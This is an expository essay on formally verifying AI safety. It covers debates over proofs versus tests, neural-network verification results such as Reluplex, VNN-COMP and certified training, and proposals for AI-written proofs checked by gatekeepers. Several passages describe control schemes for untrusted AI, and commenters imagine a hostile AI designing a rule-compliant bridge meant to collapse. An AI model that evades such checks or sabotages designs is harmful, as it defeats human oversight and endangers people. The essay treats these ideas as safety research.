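In August 2019 two researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment, disagreed about whether proof would be hard. One argued that if people learned to detect when an AI was working out how to deceive them, building an AI that provably never did so would take little extra work, meaning that a team of experts could reliably do it in a year or two. The other replied that a test covers only one situation, while a proof has to cover all of them. Someone might be able to tell from Bob's conversations with Alice that he is manipulating her, the sceptic said, but proving that he will never manipulate anyone seems impossible.

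The advocate answered with the example of a sorting function. Proving that the function is correct takes the same insight as writing it, so the proof adds little work once the function exists. On this view, alignment still required an insight into what "aligned" means, and a developer who had it would build the AI to pass the check by construction. Looking for a proof after the system was finished would be the wrong approach.

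The sceptic doubted that such an insight existed. Words like "deception" and "want" have clear cases and borderline ones, and no formal definition would sort every case correctly. That makes proof very difficult, but testing is still fairly easy because testers can look for clear cases. Other engineers also seemed to manage with tests, such as wind tunnels for rockets and crash tests for cars. The advocate disputed this too, replying that engineers begin with an understanding of how their design works and use tests to catch mistakes and effects they left out. Engineers also often make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows what quantity to increase to give an AI a similar safety margin.

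The advocate's position on proofs was less demanding than it sounded. The advocate thought people were probably doomed without proofs, but mainly because the lack of a proof would show a lack of understanding. The proofs themselves would play a minor part. This weakens the case for obtaining proofs as such. If a language model wrote a valid proof that nobody could follow, developers would have the guarantee but not the understanding for which this advocate valued proofs.

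### Doubts about careers and a $1,000 prize

Quinn Dougherty, who had learned to write proofs in Coq, asked in 2021 whether people worried about AI catastrophe should become experts in verification tools. He put the probability that the answer was "no" between two thirds and three quarters. His main reason was that verification helps only if a safe AI can be formally specified, and it might be specifiable only in words that no computer could use, or not at all. Russell had promised "provably beneficial" AI in *Human Compatible*, but Dougherty couldn't find a path in the book from Russell's principles to a proof about software.

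Dougherty also argued directly from cost, writing that a method that takes ten times as much engineering effort is effectively a non-starter. Only the highest estimate of seL4's relative cost comes close to that. He illustrated the problem of timing with a story set in 2045. Researchers discover a safe way to train AI in 2035, companies build products on loose versions of it within a few years, and only in 2043 does someone publish a full formal specification. By then the unproved products run much of the economy, and nobody acts on the paper. If the specification had appeared one year after the discovery, a standards body could have required it. The outcome depends on how soon the specification follows the discovery and on whether anyone adopts it. Free proofs would shorten the delay but might do nothing for adoption.

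A researcher at Anthropic, an AI company, who had done half of a PhD on software testing and verification, set a more technical challenge. It concerned EfficientNet, a standard type of image-recognition network, trained to recognise handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. The challenge was to prove, without running the network, the largest possible change in the probability it gives to any digit when the last bit of one pixel changes. The researcher offered $1,000 for a proof before 2023, and offered to bet that nobody would prove anything comparable about a model like GPT-3 by 2040.

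One reply shows how much the answer depends on being free to change the network. Each pixel is a number from 0 to 255. The respondent proposed editing the first layers to turn every value up to 127 into 0 and every higher value into 1. Changing the last bit turns 127 into 126, or 128 into 129, but never moves a pixel across the boundary. The rest of the network would receive the same input, so the largest possible change in its output is zero. The challenger was willing to pay if the trick worked, but noted that it was nothing like a proof of safety. The trick also discarded almost all the information about brightness, which does no harm when reading digits but could be ruinous in other tasks.

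Another researcher thought the challenge missed the point. On this view, theorists would design systems that were easier to reason about, and would prove general results about them from assumptions about people and the physical world. Once people could state the right theorem, they might get the AI to prove it. A system could even include a gatekeeper that required proofs of safety from the system's untrusted part. The challenger agreed that being able to state theorems about AGI was necessary, but thought it far from sufficient, because realistic assumptions about people are hard to formalise and proofs about very large models were far beyond the state of the art. Even a proved design can fail on real hardware. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a later defence of Yudkowsky's views, gives the example of the "rowhammer" attack, in which a program changes a protected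 memory cell by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side of it.

### The argument in seven premises

The strongest version of the objection combines points from several of these researchers:

1. Developers compete to build advanced AI, and those who fall well behind have little influence on which systems people use. (Not about the price of finding proofs.)
2. Developers and governments will not all agree to wait for proofs or to accept weaker systems. (Not about price.)
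3. The most capable systems will owe their abilities to learned components. (Not about price.)
4. A proof that such a system is safe must cover what its learned components do. (Not about price.)
5. Nobody can write a specification and a world model that rule out the harms in question. (Not about price.)
6. Learned components of competitive size are too complex to prove such things about, and making them simpler would make them less capable. (Partly about price.)
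7. People with rare skills need years to find the proofs and must repair them after every change. (About price.)

Therefore, a developer who insists on a proof of safety will finish late, build a weaker system or never get the proof, and other developers will build the AI that people use.

The last three premises describe separate obstacles, and any one of them supports the conclusion if the first four are true. If proofs took little effort to produce, the seventh premise would be false, but the rest of the argument would stand. A better prover would overcome the complexity obstacle only in some cases. It will help if a reasonably short proof exists but is hard to find. If even the shortest proof is astronomically long, or the network doesn't have the property, no prover can help, and developers must change the network.

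Researchers on the other side mostly attacked the fourth and sixth premises. Fisher's monitor, Muehlhauser's top control layer and the gatekeeper are all meant to make a system safe without a proof about its learned components. Christiano and the 2019 advocate hoped that developers could build systems with proof in mind from the start. Few of them relied on large teams of human proof-writers. As early as 2005, Yudkowsky expected machines to write the proofs, so the seventh premise was a weak reply to the more ambitious plans. It was a stronger reply to anyone who hoped to verify AI with the methods of the time, as the seL4 team had verified a kernel.

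### A safe prover with nothing useful to prove

Yudkowsky raised a different objection in 2021, which would stand even if proofs took no effort to produce. He considered a powerful AI whose only output is theorems with machine-checked proofs. It can't give persuasive bad advice or send instructions to a laboratory, so it may be much safer than an AI that acts in the world. But it is hard to see how people would use it to prevent a catastrophe, because they would have to state a theorem whose proof would save the world, and nobody knew of one.

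Such a prover would be valuable to mathematicians and to engineers who want correct software. Yudkowsky set a higher bar because he thought other developers would soon build dangerous AI, and that whoever had a safe AI would need to use it to stop them. Neither a proof of a famous conjecture nor a perfect operating system would do that. Someone who expects milder competition, or who wants a prover only to secure the software around other AI systems, can accept a lower bar and find many uses for it.

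The most useful theorems might also be the most dangerous to ask about. In one discussion of theorem-provers, a participant suggested that searching for a proof may be harmless in itself, but that a question about powerful AI systems would lead the prover to reason about dangerous searches for plans. People would then be a couple of commands away from running such a plan in reality. The participant admitted to being very vague about what this meant.

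## Proofs about trained neural networks before 2023

Experiments can partly answer whether learned components are too complex to prove things about. Between 2017 and the end of 2022, verification researchers used software to automatically prove properties of working neural networks. But the networks were small and the properties narrow, and networks trained to be easy to verify were much less accurate than ordinary ones. The competitiveness objection rested on this evidence at the time.

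Kathleen Fisher complained that the reasons a hand-written program works may exist only in the programmer's head. With a trained network, even the developers don't know those reasons. They choose the training data and the number of layers, and training then sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody wrote the weights to a specification or documented why they work. Someone can write a specification afterwards, but the network may not satisfy it, and a verifier can use only the network's arithmetic to find out whether it does.

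### A network with two units

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The usual choice in this research was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A ReLU is active when its total is positive, passing the total on unchanged, and inactive when the total is negative, outputting zero. Either state is easy to reason about because the output is a straight-line function of the input, but it is difficult to reason about a unit without knowing which state it will be in.

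The property that researchers studied most was robustness, which means that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. For a given input *x* and a limit ε, a classifier *f* is robust at *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose components each differ from those of *x* by at most ε

For an image, ε limits how much the brightness of each pixel may change. Robustness requires only that the network's answer stay the same under such changes, so there is no need to define a pedestrian in pixels.

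A network with one input and two units is enough to show why proofs are hard. Let *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose that the specification requires *y* to be at most 1.5. The quickest approach is to bound each unit separately. Neither can output more than 1, so *y* is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the specification. The units can't both output 1 at once, because the first does so only when *x* is 1 and the second only when *x* is −1. Splitting into two cases gives the exact bound. If *x* is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is zero or less, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. So *y* never exceeds 1, and the specification holds.

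A unit is undecided if some permitted inputs make it active and others make it inactive. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so *n* of them can produce up to 2^*n* cases. For 300 undecided units, the maximum is about 2 × 10^90. A computer that settled a billion cases every second would need more than 10^73 years to settle that many.

### Why no method is fast for every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete. NP problems are those whose solutions are easy to check, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest of them. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

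The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, called 3-SAT, into a question about a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*)))

If all three parts are false, the sum in the inner brackets is 0 and the result is 0. If one or more are true, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is exactly 1. A final unit adds up the results for all the clauses. The total can equal the number of clauses if and only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. (A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly too.

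A network's violation of its specification is easy to confirm once someone has found a bad input, because anyone can run the network on it. There may be no comparably short proof that a network satisfies its specification. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, some true properties of networks have no short, quickly checkable proofs, so a more skilful prover wouldn't help with them. This is a worst-case result that relies on networks built to encode logic puzzles, and it leaves open how hard trained networks are to verify in practice.

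### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests couldn't rule out bad advice in situations that weren't simulated.

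Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, the angle at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The advice with the lowest score is the best.

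Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints, to search for an input that violates the specification. It temporarily allows a ReLU's recorded output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only after repairing that unit five times. After it had split about 10% of the units, the resulting bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. Earlier verifiers had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

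Katz and colleagues tried ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
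| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |

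Apart from the runs that timed out, the ten properties took about ten days of computing time. For the first one, Reluplex examined about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum. Software had always found the proofs about networks, so the speed and cost of human proof-writers were never the main difficulty. The limit was the amount of computation, which rose steeply with the size of the network and the range of inputs. The strong-turn property, which timed out, covered almost the whole range of possible encounters.

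The experiment also revealed problems that testing alone might not have resolved. The counterexample to the violated property in the table was an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already hinted at this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Retraining can change every weight, so they would have to run all the proofs for that network again. In another case, the problem was in the specification. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder was distant and slow, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. The researchers later decided that the violations were acceptable because the networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

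These specifications were possible because the inputs are named physical quantities. "Straight ahead and approaching", for example, means a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a narrow range of angles and headings, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. But none of the ten properties is that the aircraft will not collide. Proving that would require a world model of how both aircraft move after the advice, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work.

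They also tested robustness at five arbitrarily chosen inputs to one network. At one of these inputs, proving robustness to changes of up to 0.01 took 6 seconds, while proving it for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours. A larger range of inputs leaves more units undecided. They also wanted to prove global robustness, meaning that no small change to any input could alter the scores by much. This requires the verifier to compare two copies of the network over the entire input space, and they managed it only for small networks.

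### Bounds instead of cases

The alternative to splitting was bound propagation. A verifier starts with the range of permitted inputs, computes a range for every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute the second layer's, and continues to the output. This is fast but incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a true property. The bound of 2 in the two-unit example came from the crudest version, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit.

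A better version keeps track of how each unit depends on its input. If a ReLU's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* below zero and *u* above it, its output is never more than

*u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

This is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, both units have inputs between −1 and 1, so the first outputs at most (*x* + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − *x*)/2. These two limits add up to 1 for every *x*, which proves the exact bound without splitting.

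The technique is called convex relaxation because it replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a filled-in triangle, a convex shape that standard optimisation methods handle efficiently. However, the triangle includes points the real unit can never reach. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(*x*) and the network subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0. But at *x* = 0 the triangle includes every output from 0 to 1/2, so the verifier can't rule out one unit outputting 1/2 while the other outputs 0, which would give a result of 1/2. These errors build up in a deep network, because loose bounds in one layer make the bounds in the next layer looser.

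In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of existing verifiers all approximate one ideal method. This method is the best possible relaxation that treats each unit separately, and no verifier in the family can outperform it. They computed it for a range of networks, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and found that it was only slightly better than the fast approximations.

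Their results for networks that recognise handwritten digits show the size of the gap. The three networks below have the same design, with 200 hidden units. ε is the permitted change in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | ε | Errors on unaltered images | Errors under attack | Errors a fast method can't rule out | Errors the ideal can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1% | 20.4% | 75.9% | 65.7% |
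| On images altered by an attacker | 0.1 | 3.3% | 15.9% | 71.3% | 61.6% |
| To be provable | 0.1 | 4.1% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 17.2% |

The true error rate is between the figures in the attack column and the last column. For the ordinary network, that leaves about 45% of the images unsettled. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit narrowed the range only to 20.4–48.7%, even though this network was smaller than the ones in ACAS Xu. For the network trained to be provable, the same solver finished in time and found an exact error rate of 14.5%. How hard a network was to verify therefore depended heavily on its training, as well as on its size.

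The barrier applied only to methods that relax each unit's ReLU function separately, whereas the NP-completeness result applies to all techniques. Salman and colleagues noted that a verifier could get past the barrier by considering several units together or by combining relaxation with splitting. They also accepted that loose bounds might not matter if developers trained networks for which the bounds were accurate. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) described a tighter relaxation that takes account of all the inputs to a unit. A fast algorithm based on it outperformed the 2019 ideal on a standard set of networks.

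### The verification competition, 2020–2022

In 2020, researchers began comparing their tools in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest network had 855,600 parameters (weights and constants) in 2020, 42 million in 2021 and 138 million in 2022. The deepest network had 8 layers in 2020 and 27 in 2022. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest edition.

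The leading tools of 2022 combined the two approaches. They propagated bounds on graphics processors, and where the bounds were too loose, they split the problem and tried again on each part. This made them far faster than Reluplex, but Brix and colleagues note that the computation required still grew exponentially with the number of successive splits a proof needed.

The figure of 138 million parameters overstates what verifiers could handle, because it is the size of VGGNet16, a network in the contest that nobody had fully verified. VGGNet16 is an image classifier with 13.6 million units. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists how many input values could vary in each set of problems. For VGGNet16 the number ranged from one to 95,000. If only one value can change, most units may never switch state, and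 the proof can be fairly easy even for a large network. The next largest image classifiers in the contest had at most 287,000 units. Brix and colleagues still counted large networks as an open challenge when many inputs could vary at once, and found even some small networks intractable if they had been trained without regularization. GPT-3, which came out in the year of the first contest, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGGNet16.

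Some of the problems had specifications closer to engineering practice than robustness. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, submitted networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. One requirement was that the estimate stay within an expected range when the sensor readings were in a given range. In another set of problems, the task was to prove a limit on the error of networks that predict where a database has stored a record. As with ACAS Xu, the inputs and outputs had definite meanings, so people could write down what the networks should do.

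The winning tools generally reported that a property held without giving a formal proof that a proof assistant could recheck, so the organisers usually had no independent way to confirm the result. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation if the tool could produce a working counterexample, and penalised the tool if it couldn't. Brix and colleagues also report that few or none of the tools allowed properly for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, so even a tool with correct mathematics could reach a wrong conclusion. Reluplex had the same weakness. Brix and colleagues suggested that future contests might reward tools for producing proofs that other software could check.

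### The accuracy that provable networks gave up

The third network in Salman and colleagues' comparison suggests a remedy, which is to train networks so that they are easy to verify. This is called certified training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on its training examples, whereas certified training reduces an upper bound on the errors that any permitted change to those examples could cause. Researchers then report the network's standard accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. They also report its certified accuracy, which is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change would alter the answer.

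The usual test was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) used the crudest kind of bounds, which worked surprisingly well for training. For pixel changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range of brightness, the network had a standard accuracy of 49.5% and a certified accuracy of 32.0%. Good ordinary classifiers at the time scored about 95%, and guessing would give 10%. The loss of accuracy is smaller when the permitted change is smaller. At 2/255, the same training method reaches a standard accuracy of about 67% and a certified accuracy of about 56% in *CTBENCH* (2024), a later comparison.

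The comparison with 95% is somewhat unfair to certified training, because ordinary networks do much worse under attack. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who could change each pixel by 0.05 raised the error rate of an ordinary digit classifier from 2% to 53%. A buyer who expects attacks might prefer the provable network. But most buyers also care about performance on ordinary inputs, where a fall from 95% to 50% is a very large alignment tax.

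Accuracy fell because the bounds are accurate only for a restricted kind of network, and training has to push the weights towards that kind. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found on CIFAR-10 that the pressure needed to make the bounds tight severely reduced standard accuracy. When the permitted changes were very small, it even reduced certified accuracy, because the network misclassified so many more unaltered images. Salman and colleagues' figures show the same trade-off on handwritten digits, a much easier task. As they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their provable network's error rate on unaltered images rose from 4% to 16%, 39% and 68%.

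Researchers looked for compromises between accuracy and ease of verification. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2021 and 2022, wanted networks for the 2022 contest that were neither trivial nor hopeless to verify. According to the team's account, which Müller and colleagues reproduce, pure certified training produced inaccurate networks that were easy to verify, training only on attacked images produced networks that nobody could verify, and a mixture of the two worked best. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the network with the most ReLUs had a standard accuracy of 53%, and a simple verifier could certify an accuracy of 30% for changes of up to 1/255. *Certified Training* (2022) reduced the pressure on the weights in another way, by computing bounds for only a small part of the permitted region during training and leaving the full proof to a verifier afterwards. The extra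 computing was modest, at about seven hours for CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card. The loss of accuracy remained, and at the start of 2023 Brix and colleagues still described it as severe.

This is good evidence for the sixth premise, that making networks simple enough to prove things about makes them less capable. However, it is limited to image classifiers and the methods of those years, and it concerns a very modest property. Certified accuracy covers small changes to test images that people have already labelled. For a new photograph, a verifier can show that small changes won't alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is right.

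### Proving the training code correct

A developer who can't prove much about a network might try to prove that the software that trained it has no bugs. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) did this with Certigrad, a system they wrote and verified in Lean. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, funded the work.

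Training repeatedly asks how a small change to each weight would affect the network's cost, a number that measures how badly it is doing. The answer is called the gradient, and a bug in the code that computes it can be very hard to notice. The network may simply learn badly, and developers tend to blame the data or the design. Some models also involve random choices, so the code can only estimate the gradient from samples. Selsam and colleagues proved that Certigrad's estimates are unbiased, which means that they are correct on average:

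average of the computed gradients = gradient of the average cost

A small example from their paper shows how a proof exposes a bug. The gradient of log(1 + *e*^*x*) is *e*^*x*/(1 + *e*^*x*), but a programmer mistakenly writes 1/(1 + *e*^*x*). When the programmer tries to prove the code correct, Lean simplifies the problem until the programmer only has to show that these two expressions are equal. They aren't, so the proof can't be completed, but the remaining equation contains the correct formula. In Certigrad itself, the proof exposed two errors in a short piece of code that stored intermediate results.

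The theorem assumes that numbers are infinitely precise, whereas computers round them. For speed, Certigrad relied on an unverified library to do its matrix arithmetic. Selsam and colleagues also assumed many standard mathematical facts without proving them. They reported that the method increased their workload substantially but left them with less to keep in their heads. On a test with handwritten digits, Certigrad learned as well as Google's TensorFlow and took only 7% longer for each pass through the data.

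Certigrad was thus close to competitive at runtime, and its proof is the traditional kind, about code that people wrote for reasons they understood. But the theorem holds for any data and any loss function that meet its technical conditions, so it holds whether the resulting network is well trained or dangerous. It also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Suppose a developer used code verified this way to train two collision-avoidance networks, one on correct advice and the other on the same advice with left and right swapped. The gradients would be correct in both cases, and the second network would learn to turn the wrong way.

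## The 2023–2024 proposals to let AI write the safety proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that AI should write the safety proofs, most of which would be about something other than a neural network. The proposal was meant to avoid both the labour of proving software correct and the difficulty of verifying neural networks.

### An untrusted author and a cheap checker

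Their plan applies to AI the method that Necula and Lee had used for packet filters. An untrusted AI may propose a program, a design or an action, but only with a formal proof that a small checker accepts. The AI's motives don't affect the result, because even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend the method to physical devices, with secure hardware that refuses to act without a valid proof. If terrorists tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, they would face checks in the AI that designs the virus, the chips that the AI runs on, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that release the virus.

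*Provably safe systems* describes proving as a search that machine learning would soon make much faster. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so splitting a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If a proof of length 2*n* splits into two halves that the prover can find separately, the number of candidates falls from 2^(2*n*) to 2^*n* + 2^*n*. For *n* = 20, it falls from about a trillion to about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to find good splits in programs, because programmers already divide code into small functions and have a reason why each one works. As evidence of progress, they noted that AI could prove 56.5% of the theorems in one large library in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. These were mathematical theorems that people had already proved, so the figures were weak evidence of how AI would do on a program the size of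 seL4.

They expected that deployed software would generally not be neural networks, which looked too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and AI would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They saw no reason for the code to perform worse, because they thought networks' advantage came from how they learn, not how they run. Tegmark gave a small example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically converted it into a Python program, and used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any two numbers correctly. But people already knew a short procedure for addition. Nobody knows whether a short program exists for recognising pedestrians or writing essays, and if none does, the claim that code would perform as well as the network fails.

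Tegmark and Omohundro accepted that safety might be expensive but thought it worth the money, asking whether human survival might be worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion in a world economy of $105 trillion. A developer in a race can't act on that argument alone, so the two wanted a rule for everyone, under which powerful hardware would run only code that carried a proof, much as regulators keep untested drugs off the market. They thus disputed the premise that developers and governments won't coordinate. If the rule held, all competitors would bear the same cost.

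They also argued that no other path could guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They reasoned that, since a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation that a powerful AI could find. However, the theorem sets no limit on the length of the proof. Checking every state counts as a proof, but for a large system nobody could write it down. A system can therefore be safe even if no person or machine could find a proof that it is.

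### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) combined this plan and several related ones into a single framework. Its 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell, Seshia and Clark Barrett, a co-creator of Reluplex. The framework consists of a world model, a specification and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. Every output must pass the verifier, which acts as a gatekeeper.

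Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
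| Specification (0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proof that people can read and check themselves |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a search of limited length shows how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which for a formal proof is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be readable, but they think this is unnecessary for a formal proof because people can inspect the checker instead.

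The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the verifier has proved a plan safe for *n* steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the plan will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

If ε is one in a thousand, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The world model therefore reintroduces the accumulating risk that Yudkowsky had hoped proofs would remove. One remedy is to approve an AI for a short period, then verify it again or switch to a safe mode.

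On competitiveness, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that much of the work can be shared across AI systems. Developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI, but they could reuse specifications and verification methods. The framework also lets developers build the AI however they like, so they can use the most capable network available. It may be easier to describe the world than to understand such a network, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

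### A lorry that must always be able to stop

Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, describes one way to build a gatekeeper in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She would let an advanced controller do anything that leaves the system in a state from which a simple backup controller can recover. This is a variant of the simplex architecture that Klein and Fisher had recommended to MIRI.

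Suppose an AI drives a lorry on a private road at a mine, and the specification is that the lorry never hits an obstacle. In the world model, obstacles don't move, and full braking reduces the lorry's speed by at least *b* metres per second every second. The backup controller brakes fully, which stops a lorry travelling at *v* metres per second within *v*²/(2*b*) metres. The lorry can therefore recover if the nearest obstacle is at least that far away.

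Once a second, the AI proposes an acceleration *a*. During that second the lorry would travel *v* + *a*/2 metres and reach a speed of *v* + *a*. If the obstacle is *d* metres away, the gatekeeper allows the action only if

*d* − (*v* + *a*/2) ≥ (*v* + *a*)²/(2*b*)

If the network chooses an acceleration that isn't permitted, the backup controller takes over and brakes. The proof that the lorry never hits anything is by induction. The lorry starts in a state from which it can recover, and both permitted actions and braking keep it in such a state. The network doesn't appear in the proof, so developers can retrain or replace it without proving anything again.

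The guarantee does make the lorry slower. Suppose that *b* is 8 on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. A gatekeeper that can't detect which road it is on has to use 4. It then requires 70 metres of clear road at 20 metres per second, though 45 would be enough on a dry road. If only 70 metres of road are visible, the gatekeeper limits the lorry to 20 metres per second even when the road is dry, while a rival that can detect the dry road can safely drive at 26, nearly a third faster.

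A sensor that measures the road surface would recover the lost speed, but the proof would then depend on that sensor as well as on the measurement of the distance *d*. If a neural network estimates *d* from camera images, an error could cause the crash that the proof was supposed to rule out. The gatekeeper removes the need to prove anything about the network that chooses actions, but a proof would still be needed for any network that estimates the state of the world.

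On a public street the problem is worse, because somebody may step in front of the lorry at any moment. If the world model allows for this, the gatekeeper can only approve standing still. A useful model has to include an assumption about how people behave, and that assumption may be false.

### How the proposals answered the six claims

| Claim | Tegmark and Omohundro | Dalrymple and colleagues |
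|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI finds proofs faster than people can | An AI trained only on mathematics and computer science does the proving |
| Cost | Accept a high price and require everyone to pay it | Spread the cost over many AI systems |
| Maintenance | Require proofs for changes to the rules as well | Monitor the world model and fall back on a backup system if it fails |
| Performance penalty | None expected if code can replace networks | Let the best network propose actions, and refuse those that fail the check |
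| Specification | Begin with clear requirements, such as no login without a password | Begin with limited properties, and use AI to find gaps |
| Learned components | Replace them with code, or check what they propose | Check what they propose |

Both proposals directly answer the objection about speed and offer at least a plan for handling cost. Their answer on learned components is mostly that no one needs to prove much about a large network. The safety proofs then depend more on the specification and the world model, which critics mainly targeted.

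### Dickson's five limits

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) accepted that AI would probably help with proving but doubted that it would soon help with the rest of the work. He listed five limits on what proofs could do against the most serious AI threats.

His starting point was that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this showed only that bugs in the program would not make it fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

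Omohundro replied in the comments that the world's five million bridges rarely collapse. Engineers have precise rules for building them, and an AI could prove in Lean that its design follows those rules. Another commenter pointed out that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeyed every rule and still collapsed. This is a strong objection to Omohundro's example, because he and Tegmark had called for proofs to protect people from hostile AI. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand such an adversary. He wanted proofs that covered every attack open to a defined class of adversaries, but somebody would have to define that class correctly.

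Dickson also thought the advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answered that a specification in the guaranteed-safe framework can include probabilities of harm. That is true of the 2024 paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro had written about making harm provably impossible.

The second limit was complexity. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro later said that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system that decides which DNA is safe. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine couldn't make any others. That is much easier to prove, and it answers Dickson as far as the machine is concerned.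 But it is narrower than what the papers had described. Tegmark and Omohundro had wanted AI to produce only biochemical designs that were provably safe for humans, and Dalrymple and colleagues' examples included an AI that verifies the risk of any given sequence. The list would also reduce performance, because a laboratory that invents a useful sequence would have to wait for approval.

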